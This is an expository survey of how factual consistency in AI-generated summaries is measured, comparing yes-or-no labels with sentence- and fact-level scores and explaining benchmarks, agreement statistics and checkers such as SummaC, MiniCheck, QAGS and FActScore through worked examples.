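# Binary and fine-grained measures of factual consistency in generated text

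## Factual consistency and the yes-or-no label

A text that a person or a computer program writes from a source, such as a summary of a news article or an answer drawn from a company's documents, is factually consistent if the source supports every claim in it. Many researchers call this property faithfulness and its absence hallucination. It has become more important as large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have come to do much of everyday summarising. Because people read a summary instead of the source, they can't easily notice a claim that the source does not support.

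The simplest way to record a judgement of consistency is a binary label, one yes-or-no verdict on the whole text. Fine-grained measures record more detail, such as the share of sentences that the source supports, or the location and type of each error.

*TRUE* (2022), a collection of eleven datasets for testing automatic consistency checkers, defines consistency to cover all the factual information in a text, but not opinions or small talk. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document as supported. A consistent summary can also be incomplete, even if it omits half of the article.

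An invented news item makes this concrete. The source reads:

> Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on 3 May to close the Mill Lane library. The closure will save £120,000 a year. Campaigners collected 2,000 signatures against it.

A program turns it into this summary:

> Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on 5 May to close the Mill Lane library. The closure will save £120,000 a year. Campaigners, who plan to sue, gathered 2,000 signatures.

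The vote count, the library, the saving and the number of signatures all match the source, and "gathered" is a fair paraphrase of "collected". But the source dates the vote to 3 May, so "5 May" contradicts it. The source also contains nothing about legal action, so "who plan to sue" is unsupported.

### Support and truth

Consistency depends only on how a text compares with its source. If the Harwick campaigners really have hired a solicitor, the words "who plan to sue" are true, but the summary is still inconsistent because that information did not come from the source. The sentence about the saving would still be consistent even if the council had miscalculated and the closure would save only £40,000, making the sentence false.

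In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary that contains correct outside information "accurate but inconsistent". Maynez and colleagues give a real example, in which a news article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but one system's summary correctly added "2016". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a model that replies "Paris" when it has to answer from that document. The reply is correct but inconsistent with the document, which supports the false answer "Mars".

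Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. *TRUE* counts them as errors because judgments about what is true of the world depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs, while comparing two texts is a better-defined task. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that is true and improves the summary, as when a sports reporter adds background on the game. Few of the additions they found would qualify, since over 90% were wrong. They came from systems built in 2020 or earlier, and current models encode far more facts, so the share of true additions has probably risen. But someone who checks a summary only against its source cannot tell which additions are true.

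### Contradictions and additions

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source doesn't mention China, the error is extrinsic. In the Harwick summary, "5 May" is intrinsic and "who plan to sue" is extrinsic.

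Papers define these two words differently. Maynez and colleagues, in an earlier paper, classified errors by where the material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. One of their summaries calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office. But the article only fails to confirm the description, so the error looks extrinsic if an intrinsic error must contradict the source. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it conflicts with the model's training data, and intrinsic if the supplied document contradicts or fails to support it, which would make both Harwick errors intrinsic. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt this newer usage in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, so percentages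 of "intrinsic" errors from different papers may not measure the same thing. The definitions of Ji and colleagues are more practical for judging a text against its source, since they require no knowledge of the model's training data.

Additions are much more common than contradictions in current systems. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited 41,331 news summaries from three web browsers. They used a language model to split each summary into self-contained sentences and compare each sentence with the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% were additions, which the article neither supported nor contradicted. The browsers also differed more in additions (9.9% of sentences for Microsoft Edge, 20.1% for Google Chrome)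 than in contradictions (1.8% and 3.3%). When the researchers read 90 of the summaries themselves, they rarely found outright fabrication. Most of the problems were loose rewording and added background information.

### The all-or-nothing rule

To get from errors to a binary label, an evaluator needs a rule for combining them. The usual one is strict. Take the units of the text, meaning the pieces that the evaluator judges one at a time, such as sentences. Give each unit a score *s* of 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not. The label of the whole text is the smallest score:

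label = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

The four sentences in the Harwick summary score 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the summary's label is 0. Correcting the date changes the scores to 1, 1, 1 and 0, but the label is still 0. The label changes to 1 only when "who plan to sue" is also removed.

The minimum does not depend on the size of the unit, provided that the judgements are right and the units cover the whole text. Whether we split the Harwick summary into sentences, clauses or single facts, at least one piece will contain the wrong date. An average can change with the size of the unit, because it depends on how many correct pieces there are alongside the wrong one.

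Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, find the same rule in more than a dozen earlier works. They note that most benchmarks assume the rule without enforcing it, because annotators record a single verdict for the whole summary rather than one for each sentence. Newer benchmarks state the rule explicitly. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests how well models keep to a long document, a single ungrounded claim makes the entire response "not accurate".

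### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Almost all early work on consistency in summaries used two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine sets of human annotations, all of summaries of articles from these two collections.

CNN/DailyMail began as a question-answering dataset. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) adapted it for summarisation by using the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article as the reference summary. The articles average 766 words and the summaries 53 words, or 3.72 sentences. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries of about 23 words. XSum is also more abstractive, meaning that its summaries restate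 the article in new words rather than copying from it, as extractive summaries do. About 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with about 54% for CNN/DailyMail.

Each XSum summary is the article's introductory sentence, which the dataset removes from the source. Details that appear only in that sentence, such as a first name or a year, therefore have no support in the source. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in the summaries of 500 XSum articles. All three marked at least one word in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The rate was similar, at 73% to 79%, for the four systems they tested, which were trained on such summaries.

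A binary label also loses more detail on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. An XSum summary has only one sentence, so its label is the same as a sentence-level score. A CNN/DailyMail summary has three or four, so a 0 may mean that one sentence is inconsistent or that all of them are. Both datasets are still in use, although most of the annotated summaries came from systems that are long obsolete. The model report *Thomson* (2026) includes 400 yes-or-no items from CNN/DailyMail and 1,250 from XSum.

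### Turning richer annotations into binary labels

Many of the annotations behind binary benchmarks were originally finer-grained. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three experts and five crowd workers to rate each summary's consistency from 1 to 5. FRANK's annotators classified the errors in each sentence by type. *TRUE* reduces these annotations to one yes-or-no label per text, partly because most datasets lack finer labels and partly because a binary label suits decisions about single texts. Its rules for the summarisation datasets are as follows.

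| Dataset | What the annotators recorded | When a summary counts as consistent | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (CNN/DailyMail) | ratings from 1 to 5 | every expert gave 5 | 81.6% |
| FRANK (both) | error types for each sentence, three annotators | a majority finds no error, in every sentence | 33.2% |
| QAGS (CNN/DailyMail) | yes or no for each sentence, three annotators | a majority says yes, for every sentence | 48.1% |
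| QAGS (XSum) | the same | the same | 48.5% |
| Maynez and colleagues' annotations (XSum) | unsupported spans, three annotators | a majority finds no unsupported span | 10.2% |

Under the SummEval rule, a summary that experts rate 5, 5 and 4 gets the same "inconsistent" label as one they rate 1, 1 and 1. Converting the fact-checking datasets in *TRUE* to binary labels removes a different distinction. FEVER, for example, has separate labels for claims that the evidence refutes and claims that it neither supports nor refutes. These correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic errors, but the conversion labels both "inconsistent".

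The rule for converting annotations into a yes-or-no label can matter as much as the annotations. If three annotators each object to a different sentence of a three-sentence summary, the FRANK rule labels the summary consistent, because two of the three annotators accept each sentence. In a vote on the whole summary, all three would call it inconsistent. The XSum annotations show a similar effect in real data. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same kind of error in it, which leaves about 23% of the 2,500 summaries faithful. The majority rule in *TRUE* leaves 10.2% faithful.

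Rules that sound identical can give different results. Laban and colleagues and *TRUE* both count a SummEval summary as consistent only if all annotators gave it 5, yet Laban and colleagues report that 90.6% are consistent and *TRUE* reports 81.6%. Laban and colleagues' version has 1,700 summaries instead of 1,600, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. For Polytope, a dataset with eight error types, Laban and colleagues label a summary inconsistent if it contains any of five "accuracy" errors. Tang and colleagues later stopped counting two of these, additions and omissions, because they considered them unrelated to consistency.

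In RAGTruth, human annotators marked the exact stretches of text that are wrong. Agnimo and colleagues continue the practice of reducing such markings to a binary label, giving a response 0 if it has at least one marked stretch and 1 otherwise.

### The statistics of agreement

A few statistics recur wherever researchers compare one annotator with another, or an automatic measure with people.

Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 summaries, each calls 80 of them consistent, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but for ratings on a scale, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.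 It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. If the average squared difference between two ratings is 0.5, and random pairing would give 2, alpha is 0.75.

Correlations compare two sets of scores and run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how closely they agree on the order of the texts. If people rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an automatic measure gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the order is the same and Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.89, because the jump from 0.3 to 1.0 takes the scores off a straight line.

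Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on consistent texts and its accuracy on inconsistent texts. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are consistent. A checker that approves all 100 is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. A checker that approves 81 of the 90 consistent summaries and rejects 6 of the 10 inconsistent ones has a balanced accuracy of (90% + 60%) / 2, or 75%. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranges from about 6% to 91%, which makes plain accuracy hard to compare across them.

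If a checker produces scores, balanced accuracy requires choosing a threshold above which a text passes. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids that choice. The curve plots the share of inconsistent texts that the checker catches against the share of consistent texts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. If two consistent summaries score 0.9 and 0.6 and two inconsistent ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy and AUC both need yes-or-no human labels, while the correlations also work with grades.

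## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, gave an early explicit statement of the case against relying on a binary label. They observed that some errors matter more than others and that the number of errors affects how factual a text seems. They concluded that researchers should model non-factuality as "a multi-dimensional construct and not a label". Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

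1. Inconsistent texts differ in how many errors they contain.
2. They differ in where the errors are.
3. They differ in what kind of errors they contain.
4. They differ in how much the errors matter.
5. They differ in how certain it is that the errors are errors.
6. A binary label is 0 for all of these texts.
7. Some people who use the labels would decide differently if they knew what the 0 leaves out.

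The lines before the last show only that the label loses information. Losing information isn't an objection by itself, since an exam grade also doesn't record which questions a student got wrong. The claim in the last line, that the loss matters, needs its own evidence. The line about how serious the errors are comes closest to providing it, because a serious error should change what somebody does.

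### Five differences behind the same label

Each sentence of a ten-sentence summary can be right or wrong, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. Only the pattern with no errors gets the label 1. The other 1,023 all get 0, so the label doesn't show how many sentences are wrong or which ones. Even a 1 rules out errors only if the annotator applied this all-or-nothing rule, and annotators often don't. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset labelled consistent. A language model suggested possible errors, people checked them, and 128 of the summaries turned out to contain real ones. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the human label for the whole summary correlated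 better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the minimum, which is the score the all-or-nothing rule would give. Some annotators therefore seem to give a 1 to summaries that are only mostly consistent.

Texts labeled 0 vary much more. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini answered questions about a set of documents, and 40% of each system's responses contained at least one hallucination. Faulty ChatGPT responses averaged 1.5 hallucinations, and faulty Gemini responses averaged 4. There were only six faulty responses from ChatGPT and four from Gemini, so the difference could be chance, but binary labels would not show it even in a large sample. A binary label also doesn't show where the errors are. Someone who knows only that the Harwick summary is labeled 0 can't tell that the vote count is safe to quote but the date isn't. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point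 out that correcting a text or studying how a model fails requires knowing the location of the errors.

Unsupported claims can also differ greatly in kind. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave 230 real financial questions to AI agents, which search and calculate before they answer. They checked every claim against both the material the agent had retrieved and outside evidence. The retrieved material supported 84% of the claims from GPT-6 Astra and 97% of those from the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that ran on a program called Pi, so DeepSeek was more consistent by that measure. But of the unsupported claims that outside evidence could confirm or refute, it refuted 0.2% of Astra's and 29.5% of DeepSeek's. One of Astra's unsupported claims was a correct textbook definition of "cost of capital". Another agent, Kimi K3, reported that a share price had risen 16.6% since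 January, although it had fallen about 17%. A yes-or-no label for source support does not distinguish between these two claims.

The same benchmark has some evidence on whether the seriousness of errors matters. Its scoring deducts 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion. Financial experts compared pairs of responses without seeing the scores. On random pairs, a score that ignored the fact-check matched their preferences 67.8% of the time. Deducting a flat 8 points for each false, unsupported claim raised this to 71.3%, and the graded deductions raised it to 73.3%. The gap was larger on pairs that the researchers picked because the fact-check had reversed their order, where graded deductions matched 66.1% of the time and flat ones 54.7%. The experts' preferences depended on how many errors there were and, to a smaller extent,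 on how serious they were. The comparison did not include a binary label, so it is only indirect evidence that people need more than a yes-or-no answer.

Yes-or-no labels handle differences in certainty worst. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, annotated 2,044 summary sentences and created a separate class for those that the document supports only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, the article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. To confirm the summary, a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of sentences fell into this class. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were clearly unfaithful and another 16% were uncertain, because of outside knowledge or ambiguous wording. The summaries average five sentences. Assuming that problems occur independently,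 73% of GPT-5's summaries would be consistent if uncertain sentences were accepted (0.94⁵), and 29% if they were rejected (0.78⁵). Which rate was published would depend mostly on how annotators treated uncertain sentences, which the labels don't record.

### The effect of length

Suppose a writer gets each sentence wrong with probability 0.03, independently of the others. A text of *n* sentences is then error-free with probability 0.97ⁿ.

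| Sentences in the text | Texts free of error | Sentences free of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 97% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 54% | 97% |
| 50 | 22% | 97% |

The writer is equally careful in every row. For 91% of 20-sentence texts to pass the all-or-nothing rule, the writer would have to reduce the error rate per sentence to 0.46%, less than a sixth of what it was. The binary label still reflects the reader's exposure to errors, since someone who reads 20 sentences is more likely to meet one than someone who reads three. But it is misleading when people use it to compare the care of writers whose texts differ in length.

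A yes-or-no label can rank two systems differently from the share of their claims that are unsupported. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that look up legal passages and answer from them, using 149 questions about European data protection law. One system built on GPT-4 had at least one unsupported claim in 30.9% of its answers, compared with 21.5% for one built on Mixtral, a smaller open model. But the GPT-4 answers contained more claims, with an average of 13.5 compared with 6.0, and the average share of unsupported claims was lower, at 2.9% compared with 4.7%.

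The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same at every text length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the facts were true at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. They attribute the fall to the model running out of facts it could state reliably. If the error rate rises with length, the length effect would be stronger than the table shows. But the researchers measured truth about the world, and a summariser with a long article to draw on may not run out of facts in the same way.

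The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and the result can change a lot if they aren't. The share of texts with an error equals the average number of errors per text divided by the average number per faulty text. If 3% of sentences are wrong, a 20-sentence text has 0.6 errors on average. If errors are independent, a faulty text has about 1.3 of them, so 46% of texts are faulty. If errors cluster so that a faulty text has three on average, only 20% of texts are faulty. In the extreme case, where the sentences in a text are either all correct or all wrong, 3% of texts are faulty regardless of length.

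The evidence on whether errors cluster is mixed. Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence barely predicts whether the next one is unfaithful. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between one fact and the next, but their statistic compares each fact with the average for its own response, so it would miss responses that are bad throughout. Such responses seem to exist. In *AgenticFinBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's Codex program, wrote 46 claims per response, and 2.5% of all its claims had no support in the retrieved material and no outside confirmation. If these unsupported claims occurred independently, about 69% of responses would contain at least one, but only 26.5% did. Differences in response length explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. For systems like this one, assuming independent errors overstates the effect of length.

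### When the two measures rank systems differently

Clustering of errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems each write ten summaries, each ten sentences long. System A makes one mistake in each of four summaries. System B gets eight summaries entirely right and fabricates the other two entirely.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 4 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Consistent summaries | 60% | 80% |
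| Supported sentences | 96% | 80% |

B is better by the binary label, but A has a larger share of supported sentences. Which measure is more useful depends on who is using it.

B is better for a reader who wants to forward a whole summary unchanged, because its summaries have a 20% chance of containing an error, compared with 40% for A. A reader who takes away only one fact is better off with A, since that fact will be wrong 4% of the time, compared with 20% for B. Most people who skim the news are probably closer to the second case.

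An editor who checks everything before publication has to read all ten summaries either way. A's output then needs four small repairs and B's needs two complete rewrites, which favours A. But a wholly invented summary is easier to spot than one wrong sentence among ten, so a hurried editor may let more of A's errors through. A list of the errors and their locations would help the editor most. *DealsFlow* (2026) shows that a percentage can be a poor guide to the editor's workload. Two reviewers checked 20 reports on start-ups that an AI system had written for venture capital investors. The evidence fully supported 84.2% of the 240 cited claims, yet 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. Six of the 29 corrections added something important that the report had left out, which no measure of consistency would have detected.

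A developer would want both percentages, even if a yes-or-no score is enough as a reward in training. Because the summaries are equally long, dividing the share of wrong sentences by the share of faulty summaries gives the average share of wrong sentences in a faulty summary. This is 10% for A (4% / 40%) and 100% for B (20% / 20%). B's pattern suggests a single fault, perhaps that the article sometimes fails to load, and one repair might remove all its errors. A's scattered errors are probably harder to fix. The developer may therefore reasonably choose to build on B while sending A's summaries to customers.

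Real systems rarely differ as neatly as this. The closest case in *AgenticFinBench* is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running on two different programs, WorkBuddy and DSH. On WorkBuddy, 27.4% of responses contained a claim that was both unsupported and false, against 31.3% on DSH, but such claims made up 0.92% of all claims on WorkBuddy and 0.61% on DSH. Only the difference in claims is statistically clear, so the reversal is half established. Ties are easier to find. Three of the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested had exactly the same share of faulty answers on the data protection questions. (BM25 and E5 are the search methods; the last column adds up the counts for all 149 answers.)

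| System | Answers with an unsupported claim | Average share of claims unsupported | Unsupported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 51 |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 33 |
| Mixtral with BM25 | 20.1% | 3.4% | 43 |

GPT-5 has the lowest share of unsupported claims but the largest number of them, because its answers are the longest. Even with finer measures, which of the three models is best depends on the measure used.

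### When nearly every text fails or nearly every text passes

A binary label separates systems poorly when almost all of their texts get the same label. Suppose again that texts have 20 sentences, and that one system gets 20% of its sentences wrong and another gets 30% wrong. If errors are independent, 1.2% of the first system's texts are consistent and 0.08% of the second's. In a test of 100 texts, that is about one success against none, although the second system makes 50% more errors. Summaries of XSum articles once had this problem, with every system in FRANK making errors in over 80% of its summaries. Current agents can have it too if the test is strict. In *AgenticFinBench*, three agents made true claims without support in the retrieved material in 93.0%, 97.4% and 98.7% of responses. Such claims made up 47%, 62% and 71% of all their claims, a much wider spread.

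Counting smaller units helps less when nearly every output passes. If two systems get 0.1% and 0.2% of their sentences wrong, 1,000 three-sentence summaries from each will contain about three and six errors. Almost every faulty summary will have only one error, so counting sentences gives about the same totals as counting summaries, and chance could easily produce the difference. The five best configurations in *AgenticFinBench* are similarly hard to separate. False, unsupported claims occur in 0.9% to 3.0% of their responses and make up 0.03% to 0.09% of their claims, and the margins of error overlap on both measures. Recording the kind of error does separate some of them, since their rates of true but unsupported claims range from 6.6% to 17.2%. A harder test can also help. Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries hallucinate, introduced a new dataset after scores on its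 original leaderboard bunched together as models improved.

### Objections

A binary label gives the same 0 to a hospital summary that contains a tenfold overdose and to one whose only fault is a misspelt ward name. However, if the overdose is the only error in twenty sentences, an average would give the summary 95%, and a reader might act on it, whereas a 0 would at least stop them. This is a good reason not to replace the label with an average, but it depends on how serious the overdose is. It therefore supports the binary label only where every error is serious enough to reject the text.

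The number of errors in a text depends on how the evaluator divides it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which Amazon, after a record number of sales, is investigated for a month and ordered by the police to cease operations. In the source, the company is Philips, no record is mentioned, and the police let it carry on. An evaluator who describes the errors in words finds three. One who divides the summary into questions and answers finds four wrong answers out of six, because the wrong company name makes more than one of them wrong. One who judges the sentence as a whole marks it wrong. The boundaries of an error are also unclear, since an annotator could highlight "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". There may be no correct number of errors in a text, and percentages from studies that use different units are not comparable. But texts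 still differ in their number of errors, because a wholly fabricated summary has more errors than a summary with one wrong date, however the evaluator divides them.

A wrong closing price may matter little to a historian but lose a trader money, so any fixed set of error weights suits some users better than others. That is a reason to record what each error was and let users apply their own weights. As for certainty, clear guidelines can settle whether annotators should pass the sentence about the green jacket, but they don't help a reader who has never heard of the jacket.

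The most serious objection to a finer record is that it is useless if people can't agree on it. This objection is strong for types of error. Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 4,942 sentences, and kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual but only 0.39 on the type of error, among sentences that all three had rejected. The objection is weaker for judgments of small units. When the same researchers tried having people rate whole summaries on a scale, agreement was lower than for sentences, and the financial experts in *AgenticFinBench* reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether the retrieved material supported a single claim. People can evidently agree quite well about which claims lack support, and a record of those claims is enough to show how many errors there are and where, even when their type is disputed.

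## Graded scores: counting the supported parts

Most graded scores come from the same three steps: split the text into units, check each unit against the source, and combine the results into one number. Methods differ in the size of the units, in what does the checking and in the rule for combining. If the units score *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, the usual rules are:

mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

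minimum = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

weighted mean = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

The mean gives partial credit. When every unit scores 0 or 1, it equals the share of units the source supports. The minimum is the all-or-nothing rule. The weighted mean counts some units more than others, for example those where an error would do more harm.

### Scoring the library summary

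The original Harwick summary has three sentences, and the source fully supports only the one about the saving, so the mean is 1/3, or 0.33. If the writer moves the date into its own sentence, "The vote took place on 5 May", the summary becomes the four-sentence version labelled 0 above. Its sentences score 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean rises to 0.5, even though both versions make the same claims, including the same two errors.

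Atomic facts give a third answer:

| Atomic fact | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Harwick council voted to close a library. | yes |
| The library is the Mill Lane library. | yes |
| The vote was 7 to 4. | yes |
| The vote took place on 5 May. | no |
| The closure will save money. | yes |
| The saving is £120,000 a year. | yes |
| Campaigners gathered signatures. | yes |
| There were 2,000 signatures. | yes |
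| The campaigners plan to sue. | no |

The source supports seven of the nine facts, so the mean is 0.78. If the date counts three times as much as any other fact, the weighted mean is 7/11, or 0.64. The minimum of the nine scores is 0 regardless of the weights.

We could split the text into more than nine facts, and this would change the score. Splitting the supported fact "The vote was 7 to 4" into "Seven councillors voted for closure" and "Four voted against" raises the score to 8 of 10, or 0.80. If we instead split the unsupported fact "The campaigners plan to sue" into "The campaigners have made plans" and "Their plans include a lawsuit", the score falls to 7 of 10, or 0.70.

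Automatic splitters differ in how many facts they extract from the same summary. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and five language models split the same summaries. People produced an average of 8.7 atomic facts per summary, while the models' averages ranged from 7.8 to 13.0. A summary with two unsupported facts would score 0.74 if split into 7.8 facts and 0.85 if split into 13.0.

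Small units can also lose context. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a statement that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. The atomic fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the year and the exclusion, which a checker needs to find the right figure. But if a single unit includes both details, a wrong year makes the whole statement unsupported. TriQua stores the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker reads all three together but scores each one separately, so a wrong year still leaves two of the three units supported.

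Splitting can also produce repeats. From a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with the club Corinthians, TriQua may extract the club twice, once for each trophy. If the club were wrong, the score would be 2 of 4 (0.5) with the repeat and 2 of 3 (0.67) without it. Liu and colleagues remove such repeats and report that the scores then match human scores better.

### Entailment between sentences

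When Laban and colleagues built their checker SummaC in 2021, entailment models worked well on pairs of sentences but poorly on whole articles. In an example from their paper, the document doesn't support the last of three summary sentences, but an entailment model given the whole document and the whole summary together put the probability of support at 0.91.

SummaC instead pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary and runs the model on each pair. For the same example, the probabilities of entailment are:

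| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and averages these values to get 0.67. Without the last summary sentence, the score would be 0.985. A second version sorts all the probabilities in a column into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for that summary sentence. This raised balanced accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%.

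AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with larger passages of the source, about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and averages the best match for each sentence. Its model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found AlignScore fragile. A correct claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 feet high scored 0.98, but removing the comma from "2,000" lowered the score to 0.02. In another claim, misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score. They retrained the model on about a tenth of the data, cleaned and supplemented with examples of altered names and numbers, and its average AUC on four benchmarks rose from 79.6% to 83.1%.

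*MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models that check all the facts in a sentence at once. In one of the paper's examples, a summary sentence says that airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable and that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Only three of the sentence's four atomic facts are supported, so the whole sentence should fail.

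To train models to notice this, the researchers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each atomic fact in a claim, such that only the two together support the fact. GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all these sentences. Removing one sentence of a pair produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and counts those above 0.5 as supported. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4, which cost over 400 times as much to run. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison is dated, but the difference in cost explains why small checkers remain in use.

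### Questions and answers

Another family of checkers asks questions. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and generate questions that they would answer.
2. Discard poor questions and keep the 20 most probable.
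3. Answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Compare the two answers by the words they share, and average over all questions.

The last step compares the two answers using the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The QAGS score is therefore an average overlap between answers rather than a share of supported facts. If the question is when Harwick council voted, a model would answer "5 May" from the summary and "3 May" from the source. These answers contradict each other but score 0.5 because they share one word out of two. If the question is which library will close, the model might answer "Mill Lane library" from one text and "Mill Lane" from the other, which scores 0.8 even though both answers are correct. A question about the lawsuit scores 0 because it has no answer in the source.

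With 20 questions, the Pearson correlation between QAGS and human judgements was 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.17 on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail it was 0.42 with five questions and 0.58 with 50. These results date from 2020, when the best measure based on word overlap reached 0.30 on CNN/DailyMail. Checkers based on entailment have since overtaken those based on question answering. QAFactEval, a question-answering checker from 2022, had a balanced accuracy of 66.5% on LLM-AggreFact, eight points below *MiniCheck*. But a person can read the mismatched answers from a question-answering checker and see what is wrong, which is a practical advantage.

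### Atomic facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made atomic facts a common unit for checking language models. They asked three systems for short biographies, split each biography into atomic facts and checked the facts against Wikipedia. FActScore thus measures truth according to an external reference, and not consistency with a document that the system had to work from. The counting would be the same if a source document took Wikipedia's place:

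*f*(text) = number of supported atomic facts / number of atomic facts

A system's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it answers. Each response counts equally, regardless of length. If one response has 1 supported fact out of 2 and another has 9 out of 10, the average is 0.70, although 10 of the 12 facts (83%) are supported.

The calculation assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact has support, that every fact is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the reference don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies, but a wrong date of birth would lower the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

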